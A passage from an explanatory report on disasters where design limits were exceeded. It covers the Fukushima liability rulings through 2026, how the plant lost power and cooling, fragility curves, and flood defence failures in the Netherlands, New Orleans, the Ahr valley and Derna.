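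The calculation uses a loss of 13 trillion yen, which is known only from hindsight and may be too low, since the shareholders eventually claimed 23.4 trillion. The figure covers TEPCO's costs but not deaths during the evacuation or the loss of whole communities. A company that can go bankrupt also has less to lose than the public. However, TEPCO had many possible hazards to spend money on, and a wall built before the experts had finished might have been in the wrong place. The calculation also ignores discounting, the years of construction, and protection against floods from other causes, such as burst pipes.

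### Whether protection would have worked

According to the briefing papers of June 2008, a vertical sea wall would have made the water pile up to about 20 metres, so the wall would have had to rise 10 metres above the ground, which was itself 10 metres above sea level. With an offshore breakwater, a wall rising about 3 metres above the ground would have been enough. The TEPCO official who had led the company's accident investigation testified that TEPCO could have built a sea wall (Kaido, 2018).

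Such a wall might still have failed in 2011, depending on how far it extended. In the 2008 calculation, water reached the high ground only from the north and south, but in 2011 it came over the front as well. A wall covering only the places that flooded in the calculation would have left the front open. A 20-metre barrier around the whole site would probably have kept most of the water out.

Waterproofing the plant did not require predicting the wave's direction. Doors and seals designed for the calculated depth of 5.7 metres would have faced water about 1.5 to 5.5 metres deep around Units 1 to 4, though debris and fast-moving water could have broken some of them. The Carnegie Endowment recommends putting generators and batteries in watertight bunkers or on higher ground, with watertight connections to the equipment they power. It also recommends better protection for the seawater pumps or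 a backup way to remove heat, because electricity alone would not have been enough. European plants had strengthened their defences in similar ways after a flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999.

Preventing the accident also required starting work early enough. A breakwater approved in July 2008 would have come too late, but the Tokyo District Court estimated that waterproofing would have taken about two years and been finished in 2010. The government had more time, almost nine years after the 2002 assessment was published. But measures based only on the 2008 Jogan calculation would have protected the pumps and not the main buildings, so preventing the accident depended on acting on the disputed 2002 assessment.

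### The state's liability

Thousands of evacuees sued the state as well as TEPCO. On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled on four lawsuits by about 3,700 people. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022) summarises the issue as whether the state had to pay for failing to use its regulatory powers to prevent the accident. AP reported that the court decided it did not, because the tsunami would have caused the damage even if the industry minister had ordered TEPCO to strengthen its sea wall. JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, quoted the court as saying that an accident would still have been "a substantial possibility".

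The court therefore based its ruling on whether state action would have prevented the accident, and it overturned three high court judgments that had found the state responsible. The majority's reasoning is plausible if the state had ordered only a wall designed around the 2008 calculation, but much weaker if the order had also covered waterproofing. Justice Mamoru Miura made this point in his dissent, arguing that the 2002 assessment was a sufficient reason for the state to act and that watertight buildings would probably have prevented the accident. According to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, an article by the anti-nuclear organisation CNIC, Miura was the only one of the four judges to object in detail.

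### The executives' liability

A month later, the Tokyo District Court reached the opposite result in a case brought by TEPCO shareholders. On 13 July 2022, it ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen (Courts of Japan, 2022). They were former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, former president Masataka Shimizu, and former vice presidents Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto.

The judges found that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*. They accepted that Muto could ask the engineers' society for advice, but only if he protected the plant in the meantime, and they called the delay extremely irrational. Katsumata and Shimizu were liable because they had heard at a February 2009 meeting that a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible and had not questioned the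 decision to wait. Waterproofing was realistic because TEPCO and other operators had already used it in parts of their plants. A fifth executive had also neglected his duty, but only from about July 2010, and the court was not convinced that work begun then would have prevented the accident.

In the criminal case, prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel voted twice for prosecution, and court-appointed lawyers indicted Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto in 2016. The charges included negligence causing the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, doubting that the 2002 assessment was objectively reliable, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him.

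On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final. It held that the assessment would not have led people to recognise "the realistic possibility of a giant tsunami" (quoted in Hamabe, *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*). Masahide Maeda (2025), an emeritus law professor, considers the outcome an expected application of Japan's case law on negligence. Hamabe, also a law professor, points out that civil liability requires less proof, so an acquittal does not by itself settle the shareholders' claim.

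The Tokyo High Court nevertheless overturned the 13 trillion yen award on 6 June 2025. The judges asked whether a tsunami had been foreseeable enough to create a legal duty to take precautions. They weighed the enormous harm of a nuclear accident against the importance of electricity supply, using the knowledge and standards of the time. AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025) reported their conclusion that the defendants could not have had the necessary foresight before the earthquake. According to Hamabe, two of their reasons were that the science was uncertain and that the government's own disaster planners had not adopted the 2002 assessment.

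The two courts also interpreted TEPCO's internal records differently. The victims' lawyers maintain that executives approved a policy of tsunami measures at a meeting in February 2008. The High Court accepted that staff had presented a tsunami height of at least 7.7 metres at that meeting, but found that nothing was decided about it.

CNIC reports that the High Court also stressed how much halting operations would have affected electricity supplies and prices. This is a strong reason to demand good evidence before closing a plant, but it is a weaker reason to do nothing, since waterproofing would have cost far less. Hiroyuki Kawai, who leads the shareholders' legal team, objected that nobody has ever accurately predicted a major earthquake. If directors can wait for a firm warning, they may never have to act on the rarest events, because such events hardly ever come with one. However, the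 High Court suggested that directors should face liability if a similar accident happened again.

### Rulings in 2026

Lower courts have continued to follow the Supreme Court's 2022 decision. On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court made eight more high court judgments final, in cases that had involved about 1,900 people, according to the science ministry's list, *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (MEXT, 2026). In August another group of evacuees settled with Tepco, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026).

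On 2 September the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 of 221 plaintiffs but rejected their claim against the state. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) gives the now familiar reason for the rejection, that the accident might well have happened anyway. The plaintiffs had sought 2.9 billion yen and planned to appeal, according to Xinhua (2026).

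The Sendai High Court also found the state not liable on 16 October, in a case brought by residents of Tsushima, a district of Namie. It refused to order the clean-up they had asked for, although 98% of the district is still in the zone where the government restricts return. The Communist Party newspaper *Akahata* (2026) reported that the residents intend to appeal to the Supreme Court. On 28 October the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay more than 63 million yen to 212 plaintiffs and dismissed their claim against the state, according to 财新网's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

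Under Japanese law, a nuclear operator must compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, so these awards against TEPCO do not mean that the judges considered the tsunami foreseeable. The shareholders' case, by contrast, depends on what the executives should have known and done. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court in 2025, and their appeal still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

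## How nuclear plants behaved when their design basis was exceeded

The 2011 earthquake appears to have left Fukushima Daiichi's safety equipment working, but the tsunami disabled most of it, partly because shaking and flooding damage machines in different ways. The few other plants that have faced events beyond their design basis show the same contrast.

### Safety margins, fragility curves and cliff edges

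Engineers cannot know a system's safety margin exactly, because they do not know exactly what load would make it fail. They describe this uncertainty with a fragility curve, which gives the probability of failure at each load. For earthquakes they commonly use this formula:

P(a) = Φ[ln(a/m)/β]

Here a is the load, m is the load at which failure has a 50% chance, and β measures how uncertain the failure load is. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The smaller β is, the steeper the curve. Where the curve is very steep, a small increase in load causes a large jump in damage, which engineers call a cliff edge.

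Suppose a generator has a 50% chance of failing at three times the design shaking, with a β of 0.4. Its room has an entrance 10 metres above sea level, and the design tsunami is 6.1 metres high. The generator runs normally until water comes through the entrance and stops it, so the β for flooding is only 0.05. These values are illustrative, but the two heights match the lower ground level and the last design tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi.

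| Load ÷ design value | Chance that shaking disables the generator | Water height | Chance that flooding disables the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 6.1 m | under 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 1.4% | 7.6 m | under 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 4.2% | 9.2 m | 3.8% |
| 1.75 | 8.9% | 10.7 m | 90% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 12.2 m | over 99.9% |

At 1.5 times the design value, flooding and shaking are almost equally likely to cause failure. Another 1.5 metres of water raises the chance of failure from flooding to 90%, while the same proportional increase in shaking only doubles the chance of failure from shaking.

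Spare equipment also helps less against flooding than against earthquakes. If two generators each had an independent 15.5% chance of failing in an earthquake, both would fail only 2.4% of the time. Failures of identical machines in the same earthquake are not fully independent, so the real benefit of a second generator is smaller. But two generators at the same elevation, behind the same entrance, will almost always flood together, so the second adds hardly any protection.

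According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, design standards require a safety factor of 1.5 on the ground motion of the design earthquake. They do not know whether Japan applied this factor, but they ask why nobody had applied a similar or larger one to flood heights, which are much more uncertain. Engineers can also use recordings of a small earthquake to check many of their assumptions about how a site responds to shaking, but they can learn little from a small tsunami about what happens once water comes over a wall.

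Fukushima Daiichi had an earlier warning about water in its basements. In 1991, a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, which flowed through a door and cable openings into a room containing the reactor's emergency power system. According to the IAEA, TEPCO's probabilistic safety studies, which began in the early 1990s, still left out flooding.

### How Fukushima Daiichi lost power and cooling

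The earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running, and their control rods stopped the chain reaction automatically. The shaking cut off all outside power, so the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. The plant had 13, one of which was out of service for maintenance.

For the next 50 minutes the reactors cooled normally. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, in which steam from the reactor passed through tubes in a tank of cold water, condensed and flowed back by gravity. Units 2 and 3 each had a small turbine that used the reactor's own steam to pump water back into it. These systems could run without the generators, but operators needed battery power to control them.

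The first tsunami wave, at 15:27, was 4 to 5 metres high, and the plant's breakwater held it back. The second, about ten minutes later, flooded the site. The effect on each piece of equipment depended on its position and on what it needed to keep working:

| Equipment | Position | Effect of the water |
|---|---|---|
| Seawater pumps for all six units | In the open on the shore, on ground at 4 m | All failed |
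| Ten water-cooled generators | Mostly in basements, below ground at 10 m (Units 1–4) or 13 m (Units 5 and 6) | None could run, because of flooding or lack of cooling water |
| Air-cooled generators of Units 2 and 4 | Ground floor of the shared spent fuel building | Stayed intact, but their switchgear in the basement flooded |
| Air-cooled generator of Unit 6 | Separate building on higher ground | Kept running |
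| Batteries or their panels and connections, Units 1, 2 and 4 | Unit 1's panel was in the turbine building's basement | Failed within 10 to 15 minutes |
| Batteries of Units 3 and 5 | Inside the plant buildings | Kept working |

Only one of the 13 generators was still supplying power. The Carnegie Endowment counts eleven failures among twelve generators, which agrees with the IAEA's figures once the generator under maintenance is left out. It attributes the failures to the loss of cooling water, but two of the generators did not need cooling water. They could not supply power because their switchgear, which connects a generator to the equipment it powers, was on a lower floor. Elevation was not the only factor. The surviving generator, at Unit 6, fed a switchboard that remained usable, according to the IAEA's first technical volume, even though it was in the basement of the reactor building.

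Units 1 to 5 were now in station blackout, with no alternating current from the grid or their own generators. The plant's design allowed for eight hours of this on batteries, but Units 1, 2 and 4 had lost their batteries too. In the control room for Units 1 and 2, operators could no longer read the water level or pressure in the reactors, and they had no procedure for losing all electrical power. The IAEA's estimates show how differently the three reactors then behaved:

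| Time after the tsunami | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of battery power | 10–15 minutes | 10–15 minutes | About 2 days |
| Loss of core cooling | Immediate | About 68 hours | About 35 hours |
| Start of core damage | 4–5 hours | About 76 hours | About 43 hours |
| Large radioactive release | About 23 hours | About 89 hours | About 47 hours |

Operators at Unit 1 had been turning the isolation condenser on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and they had just closed one of its valves when the power failed. Other valves in the system closed automatically on a loss of control power, as a precaution against a broken pipe. This probably blocked the cooling, although investigators have not confirmed the position of every valve. The condenser's tanks held enough water for about eight hours of cooling.

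Operators took about two and a half hours to find out that the valves were closed, and they could not restart the condenser. The remaining option was to pump in water with firefighting equipment. But just after 20:00 the pressure in the reactor was still about 70 bar, too high for the fire pump, which could reach only about 8 bar. The first water from a fire engine went in about 12.5 hours after the blackout, when the core had already melted through the bottom of its vessel.

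Unit 2's steam-driven pump was designed to run for at least four hours but ran for about 68, without battery power or anyone controlling it. Unit 3's operators still had batteries and switched off less important equipment to make them last. They used two steam-driven systems in turn, for about 20 and 14 hours. They shut down the second because they feared it would break and leak radioactive steam. They then could not lower the reactor's pressure in time to inject water by other means.

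Accidents at one reactor also made the others harder to save. On 12 March, minutes after workers had connected a seawater hose and a temporary power supply, hydrogen from Unit 1's damaged core exploded and wrecked both. Two days later, an explosion at Unit 3 destroyed more hoses and disabled the route for venting Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 also travelled through shared ventilation pipes and blew up the building of Unit 4, whose reactor contained no fuel.

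The surviving generator saved Unit 6 and, through a cable connection, Unit 5. Workers took more than 16 hours to connect the cable, but both reactors had been shut down for some time and were producing much less heat. Both units reached a stable cold state on 20 March. TEPCO had installed such links only between pairs of reactors, so the generator could not supply Units 1 to 4.

### Four plants and one tsunami

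The same tsunami reached three other nuclear plants, all of which shut down safely. The table's figures are from Synolakis and Kânoğlu, and the details of the outcomes are from the IAEA. Heights are above O.P., except at Tokai Daini, which has its own reference level.

| Plant | Latest design height | Water height | Ground level | Working outside power lines | Working generators | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
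| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 m | 13 m | 10–13 m | 0 of 6 | 1 of 13 | Three cores melted |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 m | 9 m | 12 m | 1 of 4 | 3 of 12 | Safe shutdown, after three of four reactors lost seawater cooling |
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | 13 m | 14.8 m before the earthquake | 1 of 5 | 6 of 8 | Safe shutdown, with a flooded basement |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 m | 5.4 m | 8.9 m | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Safe shutdown |

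The figure for Onagawa's generators comes from Synolakis and Kânoğlu's table, which lists two of the eight as damaged. In their text, however, they write that only two survived. Either way, the plant also kept an outside power line.

In the 2011 tsunami, water rose above the latest design height only at the two Fukushima plants. Design heights differed between plants because the operators had assumed different earthquakes. The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by a metre, which left the site only about 0.8 metres above the water. Some water still reached a reactor building's basement through a pipe channel from the seawater pumps. Onagawa's survival supports building on high ground, but it is poor evidence that a plant can cope with water above its design height, because the water there stayed below that height.

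Fukushima Daini is the more useful comparison with Daiichi. Its main buildings stood on higher ground than Daiichi's and the waves were lower, but water still flooded the buildings that housed its seawater pumps and entered parts of the main buildings. At Unit 1, the water came in through hatches and a generator's air intake, according to *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*. Three of the four reactors could no longer pass their heat to the sea.

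One outside power line still worked, however. Operators lowered the reactors' pressure and used steam-driven pumps to keep them filled with water, while pools of water inside the containments absorbed the heat. This gave workers time to lay new power cables and install replacement pump motors, some from a factory in Mie, in central Japan. Unit 3, which had kept part of its seawater cooling, reached cold shutdown in less than 24 hours.

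Daini shows that a plant can survive for a while without its seawater pumps if operators can still monitor and control its reactors. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, electricity alone would not have saved Daiichi. But it would have given workers time to restore the cooling, though their site was more badly damaged than Daini.

Daini was also lucky to keep an outside power line. Only two of the 18 lines serving the four plants still worked after the earthquake. Daini had three lines in service, and if each had independently had a two-in-18 chance of surviving, at least one would have survived about 30% of the time. Three of Daini's generators still worked, so losing the last line would not have blacked out every reactor, but it would have made the operators' task much harder.

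At Tokai Daini, all the outside power lines failed and the plant depended on its generators. Its operator had recently raised the design height from 4.9 to 5.7 metres and built a 6.1-metre side wall to protect the seawater pumps. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that the wall was completed on 9 March, two days before the tsunami. The water reached 5.4 metres, which was 0.7 metres below the top of the wall but half a metre above the old design height. The plant still lost one of its three generators, so its flood protection was evidently incomplete. If water had reached all the pumps, the other two generators might have failed as well. Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that one can only speculate about what would have happened if the wall had not been finished in time.

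### Exceedances at other plants

Four exceedances elsewhere had milder consequences. Two involved water and two involved shaking, for which the table gives peak accelerations.

| Plant | Design value | Actual value | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blayais, France, 1999 (storm surge) | Dykes 5.2 m high facing the estuary and 4.75 m at the sides | Waves above the dykes | Flooding at two reactors, loss of some safety pumps |
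| Madras, India, 2004 (tsunami) | Pump-house floor 3 m above normal sea level | About 4.9 m above normal sea level | Flooded seawater pumps |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan, 2007 (earthquake) | 0.28 g at Unit 1 | 0.69 g | Transformer fire, burst pipe, flooding in a reactor building |
| North Anna, United States, 2011 (earthquake) | 0.12 g on rock | About 0.26 g | Minor cracks, displaced spent fuel casks |

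The storm at Blayais also cut some of the plant's outside power, but its generators started and operators kept the reactors cool. At Madras, one reactor was running when the tsunami arrived without warning, and operators shut it down safely. Neither flood disabled every power supply, so these events did not show what would happen if water reached the generators, switchgear and batteries together.

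The earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa shook Unit 1 about 2.5 times as hard as its design allowed. The reactors that were running shut down, and their main safety equipment kept working. Ordinary equipment did worse. An underground firefighting pipe broke, and water flooded into Unit 1's reactor building.

By 2010 TEPCO had built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi and added connections through which fire engines could feed water into the plant's firefighting pipes. Workers relied on both in March 2011. But the company had not moved the generators or switchgear out of the basements, or sealed the rooms that held them against water.

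At North Anna, in Virginia, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake on 23 August 2011 shook the ground about twice as hard as the plant was designed for and cut off outside power. The backup generators started, and both reactors shut down safely. The earthquake moved most of the plant's spent fuel casks, which weigh about 100 tonnes each, by up to 11 centimetres. Inspectors found no significant damage to safety equipment, and the reactors restarted that November.

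### What safe shutdowns prove about margins

Most of these plants shut down safely, which is some evidence that their margins were adequate for shaking. In the IAEA's view, the 2011 earthquake showed that Japanese plants were robust against ground motion. At Daiichi, the shaking was well above the original design values at Units 1 to 5. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and North Anna withstood more than twice their design accelerations.

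These ratios overstate the margin somewhat, because peak acceleration is a crude measure of how damaging an earthquake is. The shaking at North Anna was brief, and a longer earthquake with the same peak could have done more harm. The Carnegie Endowment also cautioned in 2012 that nobody could confirm the condition of Daiichi's equipment after the earthquake without much closer inspection.

Three plants are also too few to establish a low risk. If every exceedance of this kind had a 50% chance of causing a serious accident, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three plants would avoid one. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance was below 5% would take 59 safe outcomes in a row. The case for seismic margins therefore depends mainly on calculations and equipment tests, whose results these earthquakes support.

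The record for flooding is worse. Water exceeded the defences at Blayais, Madras, Fukushima Daini and Fukushima Daiichi. All four plants lost safety equipment, and Fukushima Daiichi had three meltdowns. One serious accident in four cases is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 81%. The four cases are also not a random sample, since small floods that did no damage attract less attention, and the two Fukushima cases came from the same tsunami.

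Even a large number of safe outcomes would be less reassuring for flooding than for earthquakes, because of the cliff edge. A plant that survives shaking at twice its design value would probably also survive slightly stronger shaking. But the generator in the first table has a 96% chance of surviving a 9.2-metre flood and only a 10% chance of surviving one of 10.7 metres. To learn how close a plant is to its cliff edge, its operator has to find every door, hatch, air intake and cable opening through which water could reach the generators, switchgear, batteries and pumps, and measure the height of the lowest one.

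## Exceedances at flood defences, dams and a power grid

A nuclear plant's licence usually gives the water level or shaking that the plant must withstand, so investigators can check whether an event exceeded it. Many dikes, dams and power grids have no such figure, or have one that the finished structure never met. When they fail in extreme weather, the failure may look like an exceedance even if they should have withstood the load.

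| Disaster | Evidence behind the design | Actual load | Failures below the design load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1953 | Highest flood seen locally | Highest sea level known in the country | Unclear, as the dikes had no stated safety level |
| New Orleans, 2005 | Hurricanes of 1900–1956 | Above the design on the eastern levees | Floodwalls at four sites |
| Ahr valley, 2021 | River flows since 1946 | About three times the mapped extreme flood | None known |
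| Derna, 2023 | Floods before the late 1970s | About seven times the dams' discharge capacity | Possible, given poor maintenance |
| Texas, 2021 | Winter of 2011 | More than twice the planned loss of generation | Most of the generators that froze |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Mainly sudden losses of generation | Excess voltage | Some generators |

### The North Sea flood and van Dantzig's calculation

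On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government's Delta Committee asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the new dikes should be. Van Dantzig (1956) recalls in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* that engineers had traditionally built each dike to withstand the highest flood observed there. According to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, Dutch dikes had no specified safety level before 1953, and engineers relied mainly on practical experience to strengthen them.

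Better statistics had existed for 14 years. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted the high tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, from 1888 to 1937. Their frequency fell along a straight line on logarithmic paper, with no sign of an upper limit. After the flood, van Dantzig's colleagues refitted the line to storms that had followed similar paths:

h = 2.03 − 0.75 log₁₀ p

At Hook of Holland, the yearly probability of a tide exceeding a given height falls tenfold for each extra 75 centimetres. The 1953 surge reached 3.85 metres there, which gives it a return period of about 270 years. A 50-year record has an 83% chance of containing no tide that high.

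Wemelsfelder's line puts the 10,000-year level at 5.0 metres, based on a half-century record. It also assumes a shape parameter of 0, like the Gumbel model that failed in Venezuela. Van Dantzig wrote that there were no grounds to assume the line would hold in the long run, but he had no reliable data from before 1888. He also noticed that the highest tides tended to lie above the line, perhaps because a different type of storm had caused them.

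To choose a height, van Dantzig compared the cost of raising a dike with the losses it would prevent. In his simplest version, raising it by X metres costs a fixed sum plus k guilders per metre. If the sea rises above the dike, everything behind it is lost, with a value of V. The yearly probability of this is p₀ for the existing dike and p₀e^(−aX) for the higher one. At an interest rate of δ per cent, the expected future losses are worth 100p₀Ve^(−aX)/δ today. The total cost is lowest when one more centimetre of dike would cost as much as it saves:

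X = (1/a) ln[100p₀Va/(δk)]

Van Dantzig's cautious values for the central Netherlands were a probability of 0.0038 for the existing height of 4.25 metres, an a of 2.6 per metre, goods worth 10 billion guilders, and a building cost of 42 million guilders per metre. He used an interest rate of 2% after subtracting economic growth. The formula gives an extra 1.8 metres, or a height of about 6.1 metres. He also doubled the value of the goods to allow for human lives and disruption, and assumed that the dikes would sink by a metre per century. This raised the answer to 6.73 metres, but he considered combining the worst cases too pessimistic and settled on roughly 6 metres.

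The doubling for human lives is arbitrary, as van Dantzig admitted, but it adds only 27 centimetres because the value appears inside a logarithm. The result is more sensitive to a, which depends on the tide record. Reducing a from 2.6 to 2.0 would add 42 centimetres with everything else unchanged.

The Dutch standards that grew out of this work ranged from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*. The 10,000-year level of 5.0 metres is lower than van Dantzig's 6 metres partly because his figure was the level at which a dike breaks, whereas the standard was a level that the dike had to withstand safely.

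In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2006), the economists Eijgenraam and Morks called the cost calculation behind the legal standards incomplete and incorrect. Van Dantzig's formula returns a dike to the same flood probability after each round of building, but the acceptable probability should fall if the wealth behind the dike keeps growing.

The calculation also treats a dike as sound until the water reaches a critical height. That was a reasonable simplification after 1953, when the surge was far higher than any previously recorded, but it leaves out dikes that fail at lower water levels, as several floodwalls did in New Orleans.

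### New Orleans and the Standard Project Hurricane

The US Army Corps of Engineers designed the levees around New Orleans to withstand the Standard Project Hurricane, a hypothetical storm representing the worst conditions considered reasonably characteristic of the region. Its parameters came from hurricanes between 1900 and 1956. That period excludes an 1893 hurricane that killed about 2,000 people on the Louisiana coast and Hurricane Camille, which drove a surge of more than 7 metres onto neighbouring Mississippi in 1969. The Corps never gave the Standard Project Hurricane a return period.

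Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005 with the highest storm surge ever measured in North America. The Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force (IPET), convened by the US Army Corps of Engineers, found two kinds of failure. One occurred east of New Orleans, where the surge and long waves exceeded the design conditions, poured over the levees and eroded them. Some levees there were unfinished, lower than Congress had authorised or made of soil that washed away easily.

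The other failures occurred below the design water level. Processing Magazine's *IPET Report on Flood Control During Katrina* places them at the 17th Street Canal, two sites on the London Avenue Canal and one in the Inner Harbor Navigation Canal. As the water rose, a gap opened between each floodwall and the soil on its canal side. Water pressure in the gap helped push the wall over on its weak foundation.

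A review by the National Academies quotes the task force's conclusion that overtopping and erosion caused all the major breaches except these four. Counting breaches understates the importance of the four, because the canal walls protected the densely built centre of the city. The task force considered extensive flooding inevitable in such a storm, but concluded that the losses would have been smaller if the system had been complete and at its authorised height.

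Engineers still disagreed about the foundations ten years later. *Major levee failure investigations after Hurricane Katrina*, a list compiled by the campaign group Levees.org, summarises a 2015 paper by Rogers, Kemp and colleagues that retracted part of an earlier independent investigation. The paper attributed the failures mainly to the Corps' misreading of its own load test in the 1980s, a mistake that no hurricane record, however long, would have revealed.

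After Katrina, investigators estimated that the system, as it stood, would probably fail in a storm with a return period of roughly 30 to 75 years. Over the 40 years since 1965, the chance of at least one such storm was between 42% and 74%. A failure was therefore quite likely even without a hurricane as extreme as Katrina.

### The Ahr valley and its missing floods

The Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine in western Germany, flooded its valley in July 2021 and killed 134 people. The continuous flow record at Altenahr, the main gauge, started in 1946. Its highest value before the flood was 236 cubic metres a second, in June 2016, and the official 100-year flow was 241, according to Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler's *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023).

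Much larger floods had struck in 1804 and 1910, killing 64 and 57 people according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Flooding in the Ahr Valley*. In the 1920s the regional government planned flood defences but never built them. A house in Dernau, downstream of Altenahr, still has marks showing the height of both floods. Seven years before the disaster, Roggenkamp and Herget (2014) used such marks to estimate the flows in *Reconstructing Peak Discharges of Historic Floods of the River Ahr, Germany*. Even so, Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues (2023) point out in *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* that the state environment agency left both floods out of its 100-year estimate.

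In *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022) calculated how much this mattered. They fitted a generalised extreme value distribution to the gauge data from 1946 to 2019, first alone and then with five floods from 1804 to 1920 added. Neither fit included the 2021 flood.

| Result for Altenahr | Gauge data only | With five older floods |
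|---|---|---|
| Shape parameter | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 100-year flow | 227 m³/s | 315 m³/s |
| 1,000-year flow | 322 m³/s | 609 m³/s |
| Return period of a flow of 1,090 m³/s | Over 100 million years | About 8,700 years |

The flow in the last row is their central estimate for 1804, which they also used for 2021. The longer record gives a far more plausible return period, but 8,700 years is still hard to believe for a flow that apparently occurred twice in 218 years. Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that the largest floods have different causes from ordinary ones, since most yearly peaks on the Ahr come in winter and the biggest floods came in summer. Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues (2022, *Hochwasser im Juli 2021*) allowed for this in a preliminary calculation for the state agency by using separate winter and summer distributions. With the 2021 flood included, they obtained a return period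 of 450 to 550 years.

Sediments suggest a similar frequency. *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (Sika, 2026) reports deposits from the floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021 and from an unknown flood around the end of the fifth century. Four floods in about 1,500 years would mean one every 375 years on average. However, similar deposits do not prove similar flows, since the 1910 flow was only about half that of 1804.

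The authorities had a map for floods beyond the 100-year level. For the Ahr, they based it on 1.26 times the 100-year flow, or about 304 cubic metres a second. Other German states used either a factor of 1.6 or a return period of 200 to about 1,000 years. Like the margin in Japan's 2002 tsunami method, a multiplier depends on what the record contains. The 2021 peak flow is uncertain because the flood destroyed the Altenahr gauge before the water peaked. Berkler and colleagues estimate it at 750 to 1,000 cubic metres a second and describe it as three to four times the previous extreme value. That estimate is 2.5 to 3.3 times the flow used for the map.

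This disaster did not depend on a flood wall failing, so the main error was in the estimated hazard. But the river's flow explains only part of the water's height. Trees and wreckage blocked the bridges, water backed up behind them, and waves rushed downstream when some of them gave way. At Altenahr the water rose to about 10 metres, compared with a previous record of 3.7, and these effects accounted for 2 to 3 metres of that. A flood map that used the correct flow but assumed unblocked bridges would still have underestimated the water level.

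Vorogushyn and colleagues also simulated a flood with the 1804 flow. It covered almost the same area as the 2021 flood, including much of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where 69 of the victims had lived. They say one can only speculate whether a better map would have changed the outcome, since that depended on what local emergency managers decided. The state has since raised its estimate of the 100-year flow at Altenahr to 500 cubic metres a second, according to *Wirkanalyse und Umsetzungsbewertung einzugsgebietsweiter Retentionspotenziale für die Ahr* (Stenger-Wolf, Sauter and colleagues, 2026).

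### The dams above Derna

Two embankment dams, finished in the 1970s, protected the Libyan city of Derna from floods in the valley above it. The geologist Dave Petley notes that they withstood a flood in 1986. On the night of 10 September 2023, rain from Storm Daniel overwhelmed both. The lower dam stood only a kilometre upstream of the city, so the water had almost no room to spread out. Estimates of the death toll range from more than 5,000 to more than 11,000.

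The storm was much less rare than its consequences suggest. *Anatomy of a foreseeable disaster* (2025) combined satellite data, weather reconstructions and a model of the valley, and found that the rainfall and the flood had return periods of only a few decades. An expert assessment reported by Water Power Magazine is more cautious, because nobody knows exactly how much rain fell in each place. If the return period was 30 to 50 years, a dam in service for 50 years would have had a 64% to 82% chance of at least one such flood.

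According to Geo-Institute's *Case Study Derna Double Dam Breach*, the runoff was seven times what the dams could discharge. Water that a dam can neither store nor release flows over the top and quickly erodes an earth embankment. The upper dam also had little margin against slope failure. A slope's safety factor is the ratio of the forces holding it in place to those pushing it down, and the slope fails when the factor drops below 1. Engineers commonly require a factor of about 1.5 in normal operation, but in a storm like Daniel, the upper dam would have had a factor of 1.11 even when new.

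Decades of poor maintenance had reduced this further. *Abu Mansour & Al-Bilad Dams (Libya, 2023)* reports that residents and experts, including a prominent Libyan civil engineer, had warned about the dams for years without result. A United Nations University study, described in Down To Earth's *Aging dams and climate change led to Libya’s 2023 flood disaster*, attributes the disaster to both the extreme rain and the neglect.

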